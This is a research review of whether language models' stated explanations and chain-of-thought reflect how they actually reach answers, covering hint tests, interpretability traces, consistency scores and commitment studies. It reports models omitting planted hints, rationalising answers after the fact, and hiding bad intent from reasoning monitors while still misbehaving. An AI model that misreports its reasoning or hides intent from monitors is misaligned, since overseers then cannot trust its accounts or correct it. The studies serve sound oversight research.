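*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces two tests for small models that label a text and explain the label. The first inserts a few words into the input. If the label changes but the explanation mentions none of the new words, the explanation fails.

One input described a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. The model judged that this neither implied nor contradicted "A tall person in a suit". When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention the colour.

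The researchers tried many insertions for each input. In the worst-performing set-ups, at least one insertion exposed a failure for 37% of the inputs from e-SNLI and 59% of those from a set of commonsense questions. These figures measure how often a search finds a failure, not what share of all explanations are unfaithful. An inserted word might also change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence.

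The second test builds a new input from the explanation. Given a description of people talking outside a building, the model answered that they might or might not be "having a chat before going into the work building". Its explanation was that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. The researchers then gave it just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". If the explanation had described the model's reason, the model should have labelled the second sentence uncertain again, but it answered that the first implied the second. Perhaps the original label depended on the mention of the work building.

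On e-SNLI, at most 9.7% of all inputs failed this test. But the researchers could build a new input for only about 40% of the original inputs, so roughly a quarter of the explanations they could test failed. When the task was to choose which of two sentences defies common sense, the failure rate reached 40%.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that neither test measures faithfulness. Both tests compare one output with another, so they measure *self-consistency*, which is whether a model's answers and explanations fit together across related inputs. A model could use one internal process to answer and another to explain, and still produce consistent outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The same criticism applies to tests that use planted hints or reversed questions.

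They also ran several such tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results. Their own alternative test leaves the input unedited. It hides random sets of input words to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two patterns. They say this test also measures only self-consistency, although it gets a little closer to how the model processes its input.

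Their argument limits what passing a self-consistency test can show about whether an explanation is faithful. Failing the test is stronger evidence, but it does not prove that the explanation is unfaithful, because faithful explanations have to be consistent only if the model works in the same way each time. If a model recalls different dates in two conversations and accurately reports what it recalled in each, its explanations are inconsistent but faithful.

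### An explanation checked against the model's internal workings

Researchers have to look inside the model to get past this problem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another and the output. Barez and colleagues report that, for sums such as 36 + 59, the model combined features that do calculations with features that work like a lookup table, including one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

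That explanation is an excellent argument for the answer, since anyone who follows the school method will get 95. It would also correctly predict the model's answers to other sums, at least where the model adds correctly. It could pass both paired reviews and a prediction test even though it leaves out the lookup features that helped produce the answer. Barez and colleagues classify such accounts as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous here, because the model described a procedure that the researchers did not find it using.

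In another case from the same research, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The internal trace showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. This is much more direct evidence of rationalisation than an explanation that doesn't mention a hint, because it shows that the model derived the step from the answer. But such traces take a lot of work, and Barez and colleagues concede that the most detailed methods often scale poorly. A few traced examples from one small model can't show how common the problem is.

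### Are planted hints a fair test?

Anthropic acknowledges that its scenarios were contrived and that its questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the models it tested could understand three of Anthropic's hints without writing anything down, so there was no strong reason to expect their written reasoning to mention the hints. When METR used clues that had to be worked out in writing, the models almost always showed their working.

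The evidence supports part of this reply. A disclosure rate of 25% for planted hints doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary explanations hide the cause of the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found far lower rates on natural questions, although they also used much stricter criteria. But the problem also appeared without planted hints, including with reversed questions, in the addition example, and when Karvonen and colleagues moved a television show down a list.

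### Can an incomplete explanation still be informative?

If many explanations omit hints simply because a short text can't include everything, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, asking the model repeatedly should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. The two researchers collected 128 responses to each question. Suppose *n* of them switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen switched responses mentions it is

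1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached about 0.9 for one small Gemma model with 16 responses. It stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, extra responses made little difference to any of the three.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. But any fixed chance of a mention would produce such a rise. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user who reads one explanation would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. The model judge that looked for mentions also performed poorly. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real.

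Even if they are right about why the omissions happen, this doesn't answer Barez and colleagues, who ask only for the critical factors, because a hint that changed the answer was critical. The distinction still matters for how to treat the rest of the text, since the reasons given in an incomplete account may also have influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning with no mention of a hint could carry some of the hint's influence to the answer.

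METR's evidence for this reply is better. METR gave OpenAI's o3 mathematics problems, each with another model's reasoning and answer but without the clue, and asked whether the model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used one, and correctly said it had not in 96.2% of the others. It did about as well on clues so simple that the models often left them out of their reasoning.

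This result needs two qualifications. If only 100 answers in 10,000 relied on a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but would also wrongly flag about 376 others. And the problems were too hard for the models to solve without the clue, so a right answer with no proper derivation was probably enough to show that the model had used it.

The reasoning was less revealing on matters of opinion, where a model can write a respectable case for either side. Gema and colleagues used two models to detect answers tailored to the user's preference. These detectors did worse the more often a model tailored its answers without disclosing it. For the newer detector, GPT-5.6-Luna, access to the reasoning gave a detectable benefit when the preference was in the user's message but not when it came through a tool. So an incomplete explanation can be informative, depending on whether the task leaves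 other signs of the missing cause.

### How much the rates differ

The reply that models differ greatly has the clearest support. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. When models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56% and 81%.

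The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double its 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even within Young's study, two ways of judging the same text found acknowledgement of hints about a professor's opinion in 54% and 97% of cases. The method that gave 97% accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases about the professor, even if it didn't say that the opinion had affected the answer.

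A model's rate of acknowledging hints can also vary widely with the kind of hint. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b acknowledged 84.9% of hints overall, but only 16.7% of hints that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Some of these cases may not be omissions. Across the 12 models, only 650 of 5,976 answers changed after this kind of hint, and a few of those would probably have changed anyway, because small differences in a prompt can alter the answer to a hard question.

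Most users see only the final explanation, which was much less open about the hints than the reasoning before it. Young searched the reasoning and the final responses for words connected with the hints, and found them in about 87% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final responses. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, although a short response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

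## What agreement shows when the explanation is made to fit the answer

A final response that leaves out most of a model's reasoning may fit the answer well because it leaves out whatever didn't fit. On the argument view, such a fit is useful if the reasons are true. On the predictive view, it is useful if the reasons also help predict other answers. On the third view, it shows very little about how the model reached its answer.

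A model's explanation can fit its answer because the model already had the answer when it wrote the explanation. Developers can also train a model to make the two agree. Training it on experts' reasons, or training it to be predictable, may have the same effect.

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one network to write explanations without seeing answers, and another to write an answer and an explanation together. A separate network then tried to pick the right answer from the explanation alone. On commonsense questions with five options, it succeeded 53% of the time with explanations written alongside answers and 45% of the time with explanations written without them. On e-SNLI's sentence pairs, the figures were 91% and 89%. These differences don't show that the explanations had any part in choosing the answers they were written with.

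### Scoring how strongly an explanation favours an answer

GPT-4 once cited a hotel review's positive language as a reason to think the review was genuine and, when explaining the opposite answer, as a reason to think it was fake. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) uses this case to introduce a measure called *prediction-explanation consistency*, which compares how strongly a model favours its answer when the prompt includes the explanation and when it doesn't.

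Let *q* be the question, *a* the model's answer, ¬*a* the opposite answer and *e* the explanation. The score is

C(*e*) = log [P(*a* | *q*, *e*) / P(¬*a* | *q*, *e*)] − log [P(*a* | *q*) / P(¬*a* | *q*)]

The first term is the log-odds of the answer given the explanation, and the second is the log-odds without it. The score is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the explanation multiplies the odds of the answer.

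Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that a review is fake, which is odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. If the explanation raises the probability to 0.90, the odds become 9, six times what they were, and the score is ln 6, or about 1.79. If the explanation lowers the probability to 0.55, the odds fall to about 1.22, or 0.815 times what they were, and the score is about −0.20. In the second case the model still gives "fake" the higher probability, but its explanation counts against that answer.

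Zhao and Daumé follow an older convention that only scores above 2 count as consistent. To count, an explanation must multiply the odds by more than about 7.4. The rise from 0.60 to 0.90 multiplies them by 6, so it falls just short.

By Bayes' rule, the score in theory equals the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write this explanation after its own answer than after the opposite one. An explanation that the model is equally likely to write after either answer scores zero. Zhao and Daumé didn't calculate the score this way because the probability of a whole text is harder to estimate and depends on the text's length.

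They tested three older open models on genuine and fake reviews of hotels from TripAdvisor and products from Amazon. They first trained the models to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, and the models reached an F1 of 93% to 94%. Yet 62% of Yi-1.5's explanations, 75% of Llama-2's and 86% of Mistral's scored below zero.

These figures may overstate how often the explanations were at fault. A model that is nearly certain of its answer can produce a very negative score without changing that answer. For example, if the probability it gives the answer falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the score is −1.12. The models had also learned to answer straight after reading the review, so any text placed in between might have lowered their confidence. For Mistral on the hotel reviews, even the highest score among the explanations sampled for each review averaged −2.1, which is consistent with such an effect. Replacing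 the explanations with irrelevant text would show how large the effect is.

The prompt may also have caused some inconsistencies. Mistral once called a review genuine partly because it mentioned an alternative hotel, although the model usually associated such comparisons with fake reviews. The worked example in the prompt had given "Suggests an alternative hotel" as a reason to think a review genuine, so Mistral may have copied that reason.

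Finally, the ranking of explanations depended on how Zhao and Daumé worded the scoring prompt. Rank correlations between the three wordings they compared were only moderate, with confidence intervals from 0.21 to 0.60 (1 would mean the same order), though they call the scores relatively robust. The score is therefore more useful for comparing large groups of explanations than for rejecting a particular one.

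### Training for the match

Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to write higher-scoring explanations. For each review, they sampled 80 explanations of the model's answer and ranked them by score. They paired explanations from the top of the ranking with others from the bottom and used *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

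The average score rose by between 1.8 and 6.6 points, but Mistral's average on the hotel reviews was still below zero afterwards. The gains were between 43% and 292%, but percentages are a poor measure here because the scores can be negative. A rise from −1 to 1.92, for example, would count as 292%.

Zhao and Daumé used a form of prediction test to check whether the explanations had also become more faithful. A student model learned from 10 or 20 of the original model's answers and explanations, then predicted that model's answers to new reviews without seeing any explanations. Students that learned from the new explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher than those that learned from the old ones.

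| Reviews | Original model | Student's F1, answers only | With explanations before training | With explanations after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor | Mistral | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| TripAdvisor | Llama-2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| TripAdvisor | Yi-1.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Amazon | Mistral | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Amazon | Llama-2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Amazon | Yi-1.5 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

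A large gain in consistency brought a fairly modest gain in how well students could imitate the model, though the two gains are in different units and can't be compared as a ratio. The gain of 9.7 points is also uncertain because it came partly from students with only 10 examples, whose scores varied widely between training runs.

All six comparisons improved, so the extra consistency did help the students. They couldn't have copied the answers from the explanations, because they had no explanations during the test. But the original models were right about most reviews, so a student could imitate them by learning to spot fake reviews. The new explanations may have taught the students more about reviews without revealing more about the models.

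### Why the answer itself gets the highest score

Training for a match could encourage a model to leak its answer, as in "This review is fake because it isn't genuine".

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, built this problem into a test of the measures themselves. They studied simulatability tests in which the observer predicts the same answer that the explanation accompanies, and set out three axioms for a good measure:

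1. It gives its highest score when the "explanation" is just the model's answer, since nothing can agree with an answer better than the answer itself.
2. Its score stays about the same when someone rewords an explanation without changing the meaning, and changes when the meaning changes.
3. Its score for the answer itself doesn't depend on how accurate the model is.

Chan and colleagues compared three measures that used pretrained language models as observers, and none met all three axioms. On e-SNLI, telling the observer the answer should have raised its accuracy a great deal, but the change was between −7 and 9 points. One reason is that a pretrained observer can often work out the answer from the question. The scores also differed by 7 to 33 points depending on whether the model's answer was right.

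They then trained observers from scratch to predict the model's answers. The answer now raised accuracy by 55 points on e-SNLI, and the gap between right and wrong answers fell to about 2 points. The new measure did much better on the first and third axioms, but on commonsense questions one of the older measures detected changes of meaning better.

People also bring prior knowledge to such a test, so Chan and colleagues disguised the questions for five volunteers by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp"). Seeing the model's answer improved the volunteers' predictions by 72 points with the disguised text and by 52 points with ordinary text.

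The first axiom is sensible for a measure of agreement, but it also shows that agreement is a poor target, because an explanation can get the maximum score without giving any reasons. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn very little about anyone's reasoning from the answer alone, and recommend that researchers move beyond such measures.

Deleting the stated answer, as the paired reviews require, doesn't remove paraphrases of it. "The writer has plainly never stayed there" doesn't contain the word "fake" but means almost the same thing. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues found that existing measures handle such leaks badly, and proposed one that counts only the new information an explanation supplies to justify the answer. *Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Free-Text Rationales with Conditional V-Information* uses a similar measure, which counts information that supports the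 answer and was not already in the question or the answer.

These measures make it harder to score well by repetition, but a model could still invent its reasons. For example, "The same text appears under 40 other hotels" would count as new information and a strong reason to think a review is fake, even if the model had made it up. Someone would still have to check whether it was true.

### Whether the answer and explanation depend on the same things

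Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a link inside the model between its answer and its explanation. They call this link *label-rationale association*. They used versions of T5, a small Google model, that gave an answer and an explanation together.

In one test, researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words and checked whether the answer and the explanation broke down at the same point. One question asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. With a little noise, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. With more noise, both the answer and the explanation collapsed into fragments. On all three datasets, answers and explanations broke down at similar noise levels. If the answers had changed while the explanations stayed good, the two could not have been strongly linked.

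In the other test, the researchers identified the input words that most influenced the answer and hid up to 30% of the input, starting with those words. They then retrained the model on the altered text and measured how useful its explanations were. The explanations lost more of their usefulness than when the researchers hid words at random. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise made the answers less accurate.

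A model could pass both tests without its explanations being faithful. Enough noise will ruin any output, and words such as "hamburger" and "friends" matter to any sensible answer or explanation. A rationalisation would probably pass too, because it depends on the answer and would change with it. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe association as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

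### Giving the verdict before or after the critique

Model judges also explain their answers, and whether the explanation comes before or after the answer can affect how well the two agree. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether responses to medical and scientific questions met criteria such as telling the user to go to hospital if unconscious. Some judges wrote a critique before giving a verdict of true or false, some wrote it afterwards, and others gave only a verdict.

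A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, audited the critiques. It received the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and followed these rules:

- A "true" verdict is consistent only if the critique supports every required part of the criterion.
- A "false" verdict is consistent if the critique identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient.
- The pair is inconsistent if the critique contradicts the verdict, fails to justify it or is too vague to support it.

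This is close to the first paired review, with the judge's verdict as the output value. Zhang and colleagues compared putting the verdict before the critique with putting it after, across eight combinations of two judges, two models that wrote the responses, and two subjects. In seven of them, critiques agreed with verdicts more often when the verdict came first.

The judges may have rationalised their verdicts. A judge that has already written "true" can choose points that support it, whereas a judge that starts with the critique may list points on both sides and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from them. The prompts may have strengthened this effect, because a short defence of a verdict has fewer chances to contradict it. In the verdict-first prompt, the judge was told to give a "brief justification", while in the critique-first prompt it was told to explain why the response did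 or did not meet the criterion.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another reading, at least for weaker judges. An inaccurate critique may lead a judge to the wrong verdict, and giving the verdict first avoids this. If so, verdict-first judges should also be more accurate. They were the most accurate of the three kinds in five of the eight settings, which gives this reading some support. But in at least two settings, their critiques fitted their verdicts better even though another kind of judge was more accurate.

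The accuracy gains may also reflect leniency. Verdict-first judges recognised more of the cases that deserved a favourable verdict than critique-first judges did, but fewer of the cases that didn't. Suppose 70% of cases deserve a favourable verdict. A judge that gets five percentage points better on those and five points worse on the rest gains two points of accuracy overall (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2) without getting any better at telling good responses from bad ones.

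Another experiment in the study also supports the idea that the verdicts themselves improved. Zhang and colleagues used the judges' verdicts, without the critiques, as rewards for training other models, so a better fit between critique and verdict couldn't have helped. With a small Qwen judge, the verdict-first arrangement gave or tied for the best average result in all eight comparisons. With the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, it did so in four of eight. Many of the differences were small.

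However, misleading critiques can't fully explain the small judge's results. A judge that gives only a verdict has no critique to mislead it either, so it should have done as well as the verdict-first judge, but it did worse in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The instruction to justify a verdict may improve the verdict, or some other difference in the prompts may.

Both readings are probably partly right. To separate them, researchers could look only at cases where a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If critiques written afterwards still fitted better, the difference couldn't come from better verdicts.

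Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that judges were generally less stable when they gave a decision without first explaining it. They asked judges to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order and asked again. On difficult pairs, where the same model had written both answers, one Qwen judge was 52% less stable without an explanation, while a few top models held steady or improved. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges were most repeatable when they gave only a verdict. The tasks may explain the difference, since written reasoning probably helps more with comparing two long answers than with checking a single criterion.

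### When the auditor is a model

The auditor in Zhang's study was a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the consistency rates depend on its judgement. It was also one of three models whose majority vote decided which verdicts counted as correct, and it graded the models trained on the judges' rewards. Any bias it has, such as favouring confident justifications, could therefore have affected several of the results. The study also gave it each critique only with the judge's own verdict, never with the opposite one.

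Even strong models can be unstable judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable of the 13 general-purpose models that Feng and colleagues tested, but it gave incompatible decisions on 25% of the difficult pairs when they swapped the order of the answers. People did so on 33%, although different people judged the two orders. Deciding whether a critique supports a verdict may be easier than choosing between two similar answers, but an auditor's error rate still needs to be measured.

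The result of an audit also depends on what the auditor asks. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three model judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. Each denial had several reasons, so an explanation could name a true one without naming enough changes to get the request allowed. The judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. But these ratings barely distinguished explanations that would have got the request allowed from those that wouldn't. Given one of each, the ratings would have put the useful one higher only 56% to 62% of the time, where chance is 50%.

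The same judges rated whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. On this question, the figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. An auditor may similarly do better when asked which answer would follow from the explanation than when asked whether its reasons are good. Qwen's weaker result suggests testing each auditor on known cases first.

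### Why a mismatch tells more than a match

If a model's stated reasons led to its answer, they should nearly always support it, at least by the model's own standards. Reasons that didn't lead to the answer may still support it, because the model can write them to fit. Agreement is therefore likely in both cases, but disagreement is much more likely when the reasons didn't lead to the answer.

Suppose, hypothetically, that explanations match the answer 99% of the time when the stated reasons led to it, and 90% of the time when they didn't. A match then multiplies the odds that the reasons led to the answer by 0.99/0.90, or only 1.1, while a mismatch multiplies them by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. If the odds were even beforehand, a match would raise the probability from 50% to about 52%, and a mismatch would lower it to about 9%.

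Training a model to make its explanations match its answers removes this advantage. If explanations that played no part in the answer also match it 99% of the time, both ratios become 1, and neither a match nor a mismatch is evidence of where the answer came from. More generally, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can stop it from admitting bad intent while leaving most of the bad conduct.

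A reported mismatch is also weak evidence when real mismatches are rare, because the auditor's false alarms can then outnumber them, as they could with METR's clue detector. A second auditor can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Even a real mismatch doesn't always mean that the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a model predicted that the sales employee would leave her job, based on her being married, and its explanation gave that reason. Most reviewers would say that the reason doesn't support the prediction, but the explanation would still be accurate. Zhao and Daumé's score handles this case better because it uses the model's own probabilities. If being married makes the model more confident that an employee will leave, the explanation should get a positive score. But users of a fully closed model can't calculate the score because they don't have access to those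 probabilities.

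## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Reasoning written before an answer may help to produce it, but the model may also work out the answer internally and write the reasoning alongside. Barez and colleagues warn against assuming that the written reasoning produced the answer, while METR found that models almost always showed their reasoning when they had to write out steps to use a clue. These can both be right because the role of the text may change from one problem to another.

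To find out what the text does, researchers can cut or alter it and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, altering and replacing the text

Tests that alter a model's written reasoning to see whether it produces the answer go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham, Chen and colleagues. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues recount in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that the results varied considerably depending on how the text was altered.

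One test cuts the reasoning short:

1. Record the model's full reasoning and its final answer.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Give the model the question and only the first sentence, followed by words that force an immediate answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three and so on, and also with none.

For the question about the nurse, a model might answer 18 after "3 × 6 = 18" and 16 only after "18 − 2 = 16". Its answer would then depend on the second line. If it answered 16 before writing any reasoning, it wouldn't need either line.

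Researchers can also insert an error, for example by changing the first line to "3 × 6 = 19", and let the model finish. If the model answers 17, it used the line. An answer of 16 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line or silently corrected the mistake. Scalena and colleagues prefer cutting text to altering it for this kind of reason. The result of an alteration depends on how the model interprets the altered text, and a model that can work out the answer unaided may do so anyway.

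A replacement test swaps a whole step for unrelated text from another piece of reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step's content.

The remaining method examines the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, without changing the text. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and it normally converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to earlier layers. If it gives the final answer a high probability halfway through the reasoning, the answer may already be determined at that point. This evidence is only correlational, so researchers sometimes delete the part of the activations that corresponds to the answer and check whether the output changes.

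### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

Scalena and colleagues ran the cutting test on three open models, using competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The models' confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the *commitment boundary*. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The reasoning after the boundary often included doubts or rechecks, but the models' confidence in the answer stayed high.

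To see whether the later text mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5 in either direction.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged when the changes came before the boundary | Answer unchanged when the changes came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. That conclusion fits the first row better than the second, where changing that text altered 28% of answers. Some of the numbers they changed probably stated the answer itself. The comparison was also uneven. When the researchers changed the early text, they removed everything after it, so the model had no later working it could use to correct the error, but when they changed the later text, they left the correct early working in place.

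The text before the boundary seems to have helped produce the answer. In some cases the model was confident of one or more other answers before it reached its final one, and its reasoning was then more than twice as long as when it went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to pass through the same temporary answers, which would be surprising if the early text had no effect on the final answer.

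These results come only from problems where written reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. Even on the problems they kept, much of the text came after the answer had settled. The model may not have needed any written reasoning on the easier problems they dropped.

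Boppana and colleagues had earlier found that models wrote more surplus reasoning on easier tasks, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than difficulty. The filter drops the easiest problems, which would hide some of the effect of difficulty, so the two results may not conflict much.

### Measuring commitment inside the model

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they measured the probability that the lens assigned to the right answer, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They then checked whether the right answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

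They sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types:

- *Confabulated steps* (58.0%): the lens and the text disagree, and the probability hardly changes from one step to the next.
- *Hidden reasoning* (19.9%): the probability changes sharply, but the text shows no matching change.
- *Contradictory states* (15.5%): the lens and the text disagree strongly.
- *Silent error correction* (5.2%): the two disagree for a while and then agree again, although the text contains no explicit revision.
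- *Premature convergence* (1.4%): the model commits at least two steps before the text states the answer.

Li and colleagues describe confabulated steps as text the model writes after its answer is fixed. Their 58% figure is a share of about 168,000 recorded disagreements, not of all the steps the models wrote.

Even as a share of disagreements, the figure probably overstates how often a model kept reasoning in writing after it had decided on an answer. The definition requires a stable probability but not a high one, so it also covers the reverse case, where the right answer is already in the text but the lens still gives it a low probability. This may be common, since an estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from reasoning in which the model had not committed two or more steps ahead of the text. For Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses these probabilities, every disagreement counted as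 a confabulated step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that problem and report 56.5% without Gemma, but the definition has the same flaw for the other models.

Tests that change the text are more informative. When Li and colleagues replaced steps classified only as confabulated with text from other pieces of reasoning, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing a nearby or random step in the same reasoning lowered accuracy by nearly 2 points more. So the confabulated steps mattered less than others, but most single steps made little difference.

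The average also combines opposite effects on different tasks. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems in which each step depends closely on the others, replacing these steps reduced accuracy by 8.8 points. On a task of tracking objects as they change places, replacing them raised accuracy by 9.7 points. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a step is unnecessary just because the lens shows no change there.

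Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the reasoning was cut at a confabulated step than when it was cut at a random step. If confabulated steps tend to come late, part of this difference arises because a later cut keeps more of the reasoning.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a stricter definition of commitment and got a different result. It counted a model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer was correct, and found that this point came near the end of the reasoning. Models could sometimes answer correctly from the question alone but no longer do so partway through their reasoning. Researchers can therefore sometimes extract an answer before the model has committed to it.

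A model can also start with a wrong answer that more reasoning doesn't fix. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) collected 210 replies from one open model to a question about whether to walk or drive, where the right answer was to drive. Of the replies that chose, 95% chose walking. Letting the model reason at length barely helped, although nine of the ten correct replies came when it was allowed to. The error rate alone doesn't show whether the model chose before it began to reason or made the same mistake each time it reasoned.

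### When the user sees a different explanation

Even if the reasoning shaped the answer, the explanation the user sees may not reflect it. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning with the explanation in open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, looking for three kinds of mismatch.

In *self-disagreement*, the model contradicts its own conclusion. For example, one model reached 70 and then gave 777 as its final answer. In *post-hoc rationalisation*, the model presents a guess as a reasoned choice. One model got a result that was not among the options, and in its reasoning it attributed this to a possible typo or a miscalculation of its own. It then told the user that, based on the information provided, the correct option was A. In the third kind, the model leaves out something that influenced its answer, such as a planted hint.

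All the models showed mismatches, though larger ones were generally more consistent. Telling a model to skip its reasoning or keep within a length limit made mismatches more common. Yang and colleagues call this behaviour "scheming", but a model can guess and then defend the guess without any plan to deceive.

A reviewer who sees only the final explanation could not tell that option A was a guess. Results from cutting or altering the reasoning don't apply to that explanation, because it is a separate text.

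### Why a hard problem may require writing

Suppose the clinic carries over any patients it can't see to the next day, and asks a model how many are waiting after 60 days. The obvious method takes 60 steps in a row, because each day's total depends on the previous day's. There is a general argument that a model must do at least part of such a calculation in writing:

1. To produce one token, a standard model runs through a fixed number of layers, such as 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer builds on the results of earlier ones.
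2. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it writes the next token.
3. If the model writes an intermediate result, such as "day 12: 5 waiting", that result goes back in at the first layer, and the model can continue from there.
4. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, the model has to pass some intermediate results through the text.
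5. So if the model can solve the problem only when it writes, the writing must carry part of the computation.

Emmons and colleagues distinguish reasoning that serves as computation from reasoning that serves as rationalisation, according to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The argument gives a reason to expect computation on hard problems, but not on "3 × 6 − 2", which a model can probably work out before it writes anything.

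A simple comparison shows how many right answers needed writing. Let *a* be a model's accuracy with written reasoning and *b* its accuracy without. At least *a* − *b* of all questions must be ones that it gets right with writing and wrong without. As a share of its right answers, that is at least

(*a* − *b*) / *a*.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested 35 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy averaged 68.6% with written reasoning and 27.0% without it. The difference of 41.6 points is 61% of 68.6, so the models needed written reasoning for at least 61% of their right answers.

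This doesn't show which sentences mattered or what they contributed. Extra tokens also let a model do more computation, whatever their content, although meaningless filler can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. A replacement test can help because it keeps some text in place but changes its content.

A model that needs to write out its reasoning also may not need all of it. On ProsQA, a set of planning problems, the models got almost nothing right without reasoning and over 94% right with it. Yet in one example, the lens showed that a 32-billion-parameter model had committed to the answer by the first step. The model may have done most of the necessary computation in that step, or the lens may have picked up a leading candidate that the model still had to check.

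Across all their tests, Li, Yang and colleagues found that the lens and the text agreed less where writing out the reasoning helped more. This pattern disappeared when they left out ProsQA, so it is better to treat ProsQA as a warning that written reasoning may be least informative where models most need it than to draw a general rule.

### What models can now do without writing

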